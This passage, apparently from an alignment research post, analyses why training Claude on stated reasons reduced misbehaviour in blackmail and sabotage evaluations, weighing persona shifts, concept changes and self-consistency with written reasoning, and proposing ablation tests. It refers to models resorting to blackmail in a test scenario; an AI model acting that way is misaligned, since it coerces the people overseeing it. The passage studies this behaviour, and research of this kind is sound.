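Neither *Teaching Claude Why* nor *Model Spec Midtraining* shows that the training changed an upstream representation. Teaching reasons could strengthen a concept, such as honesty, that affects many decisions. It could also make the assistant more like a different character, the opposite of what happens when bad training data brings out a malicious persona. The effect of changing the AI's name in the sabotage test fits the second explanation but doesn't establish it.

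The cause could also be the text the model writes. After training on advice, Claude often listed its options in the blackmail test and explained why blackmail was wrong before choosing what to do. After writing this explanation, the model may simply continue in line with it. De la Fuente and Conmy saw this in their boxing experiment, where starting an answer with the stated rule made the model more likely to follow it. To check, researchers could make the trained model act without writing any reasoning first. If it resorted to blackmail again, the training would mostly have taught it to write a useful explanation. Something other than the written explanation would have to account for the change if the model still behaved well.

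The most direct evidence that training changes a model's concepts still comes from Gurnee and colleagues' experiment. Removing concepts such as "ethical" largely undid the benefit of training a model to state its principles. Running the same test on two versions of Sonnet 4, one trained on advice and one trained only on correct actions, would show whether training on reasons depends on such concepts more than training on demonstrations does.
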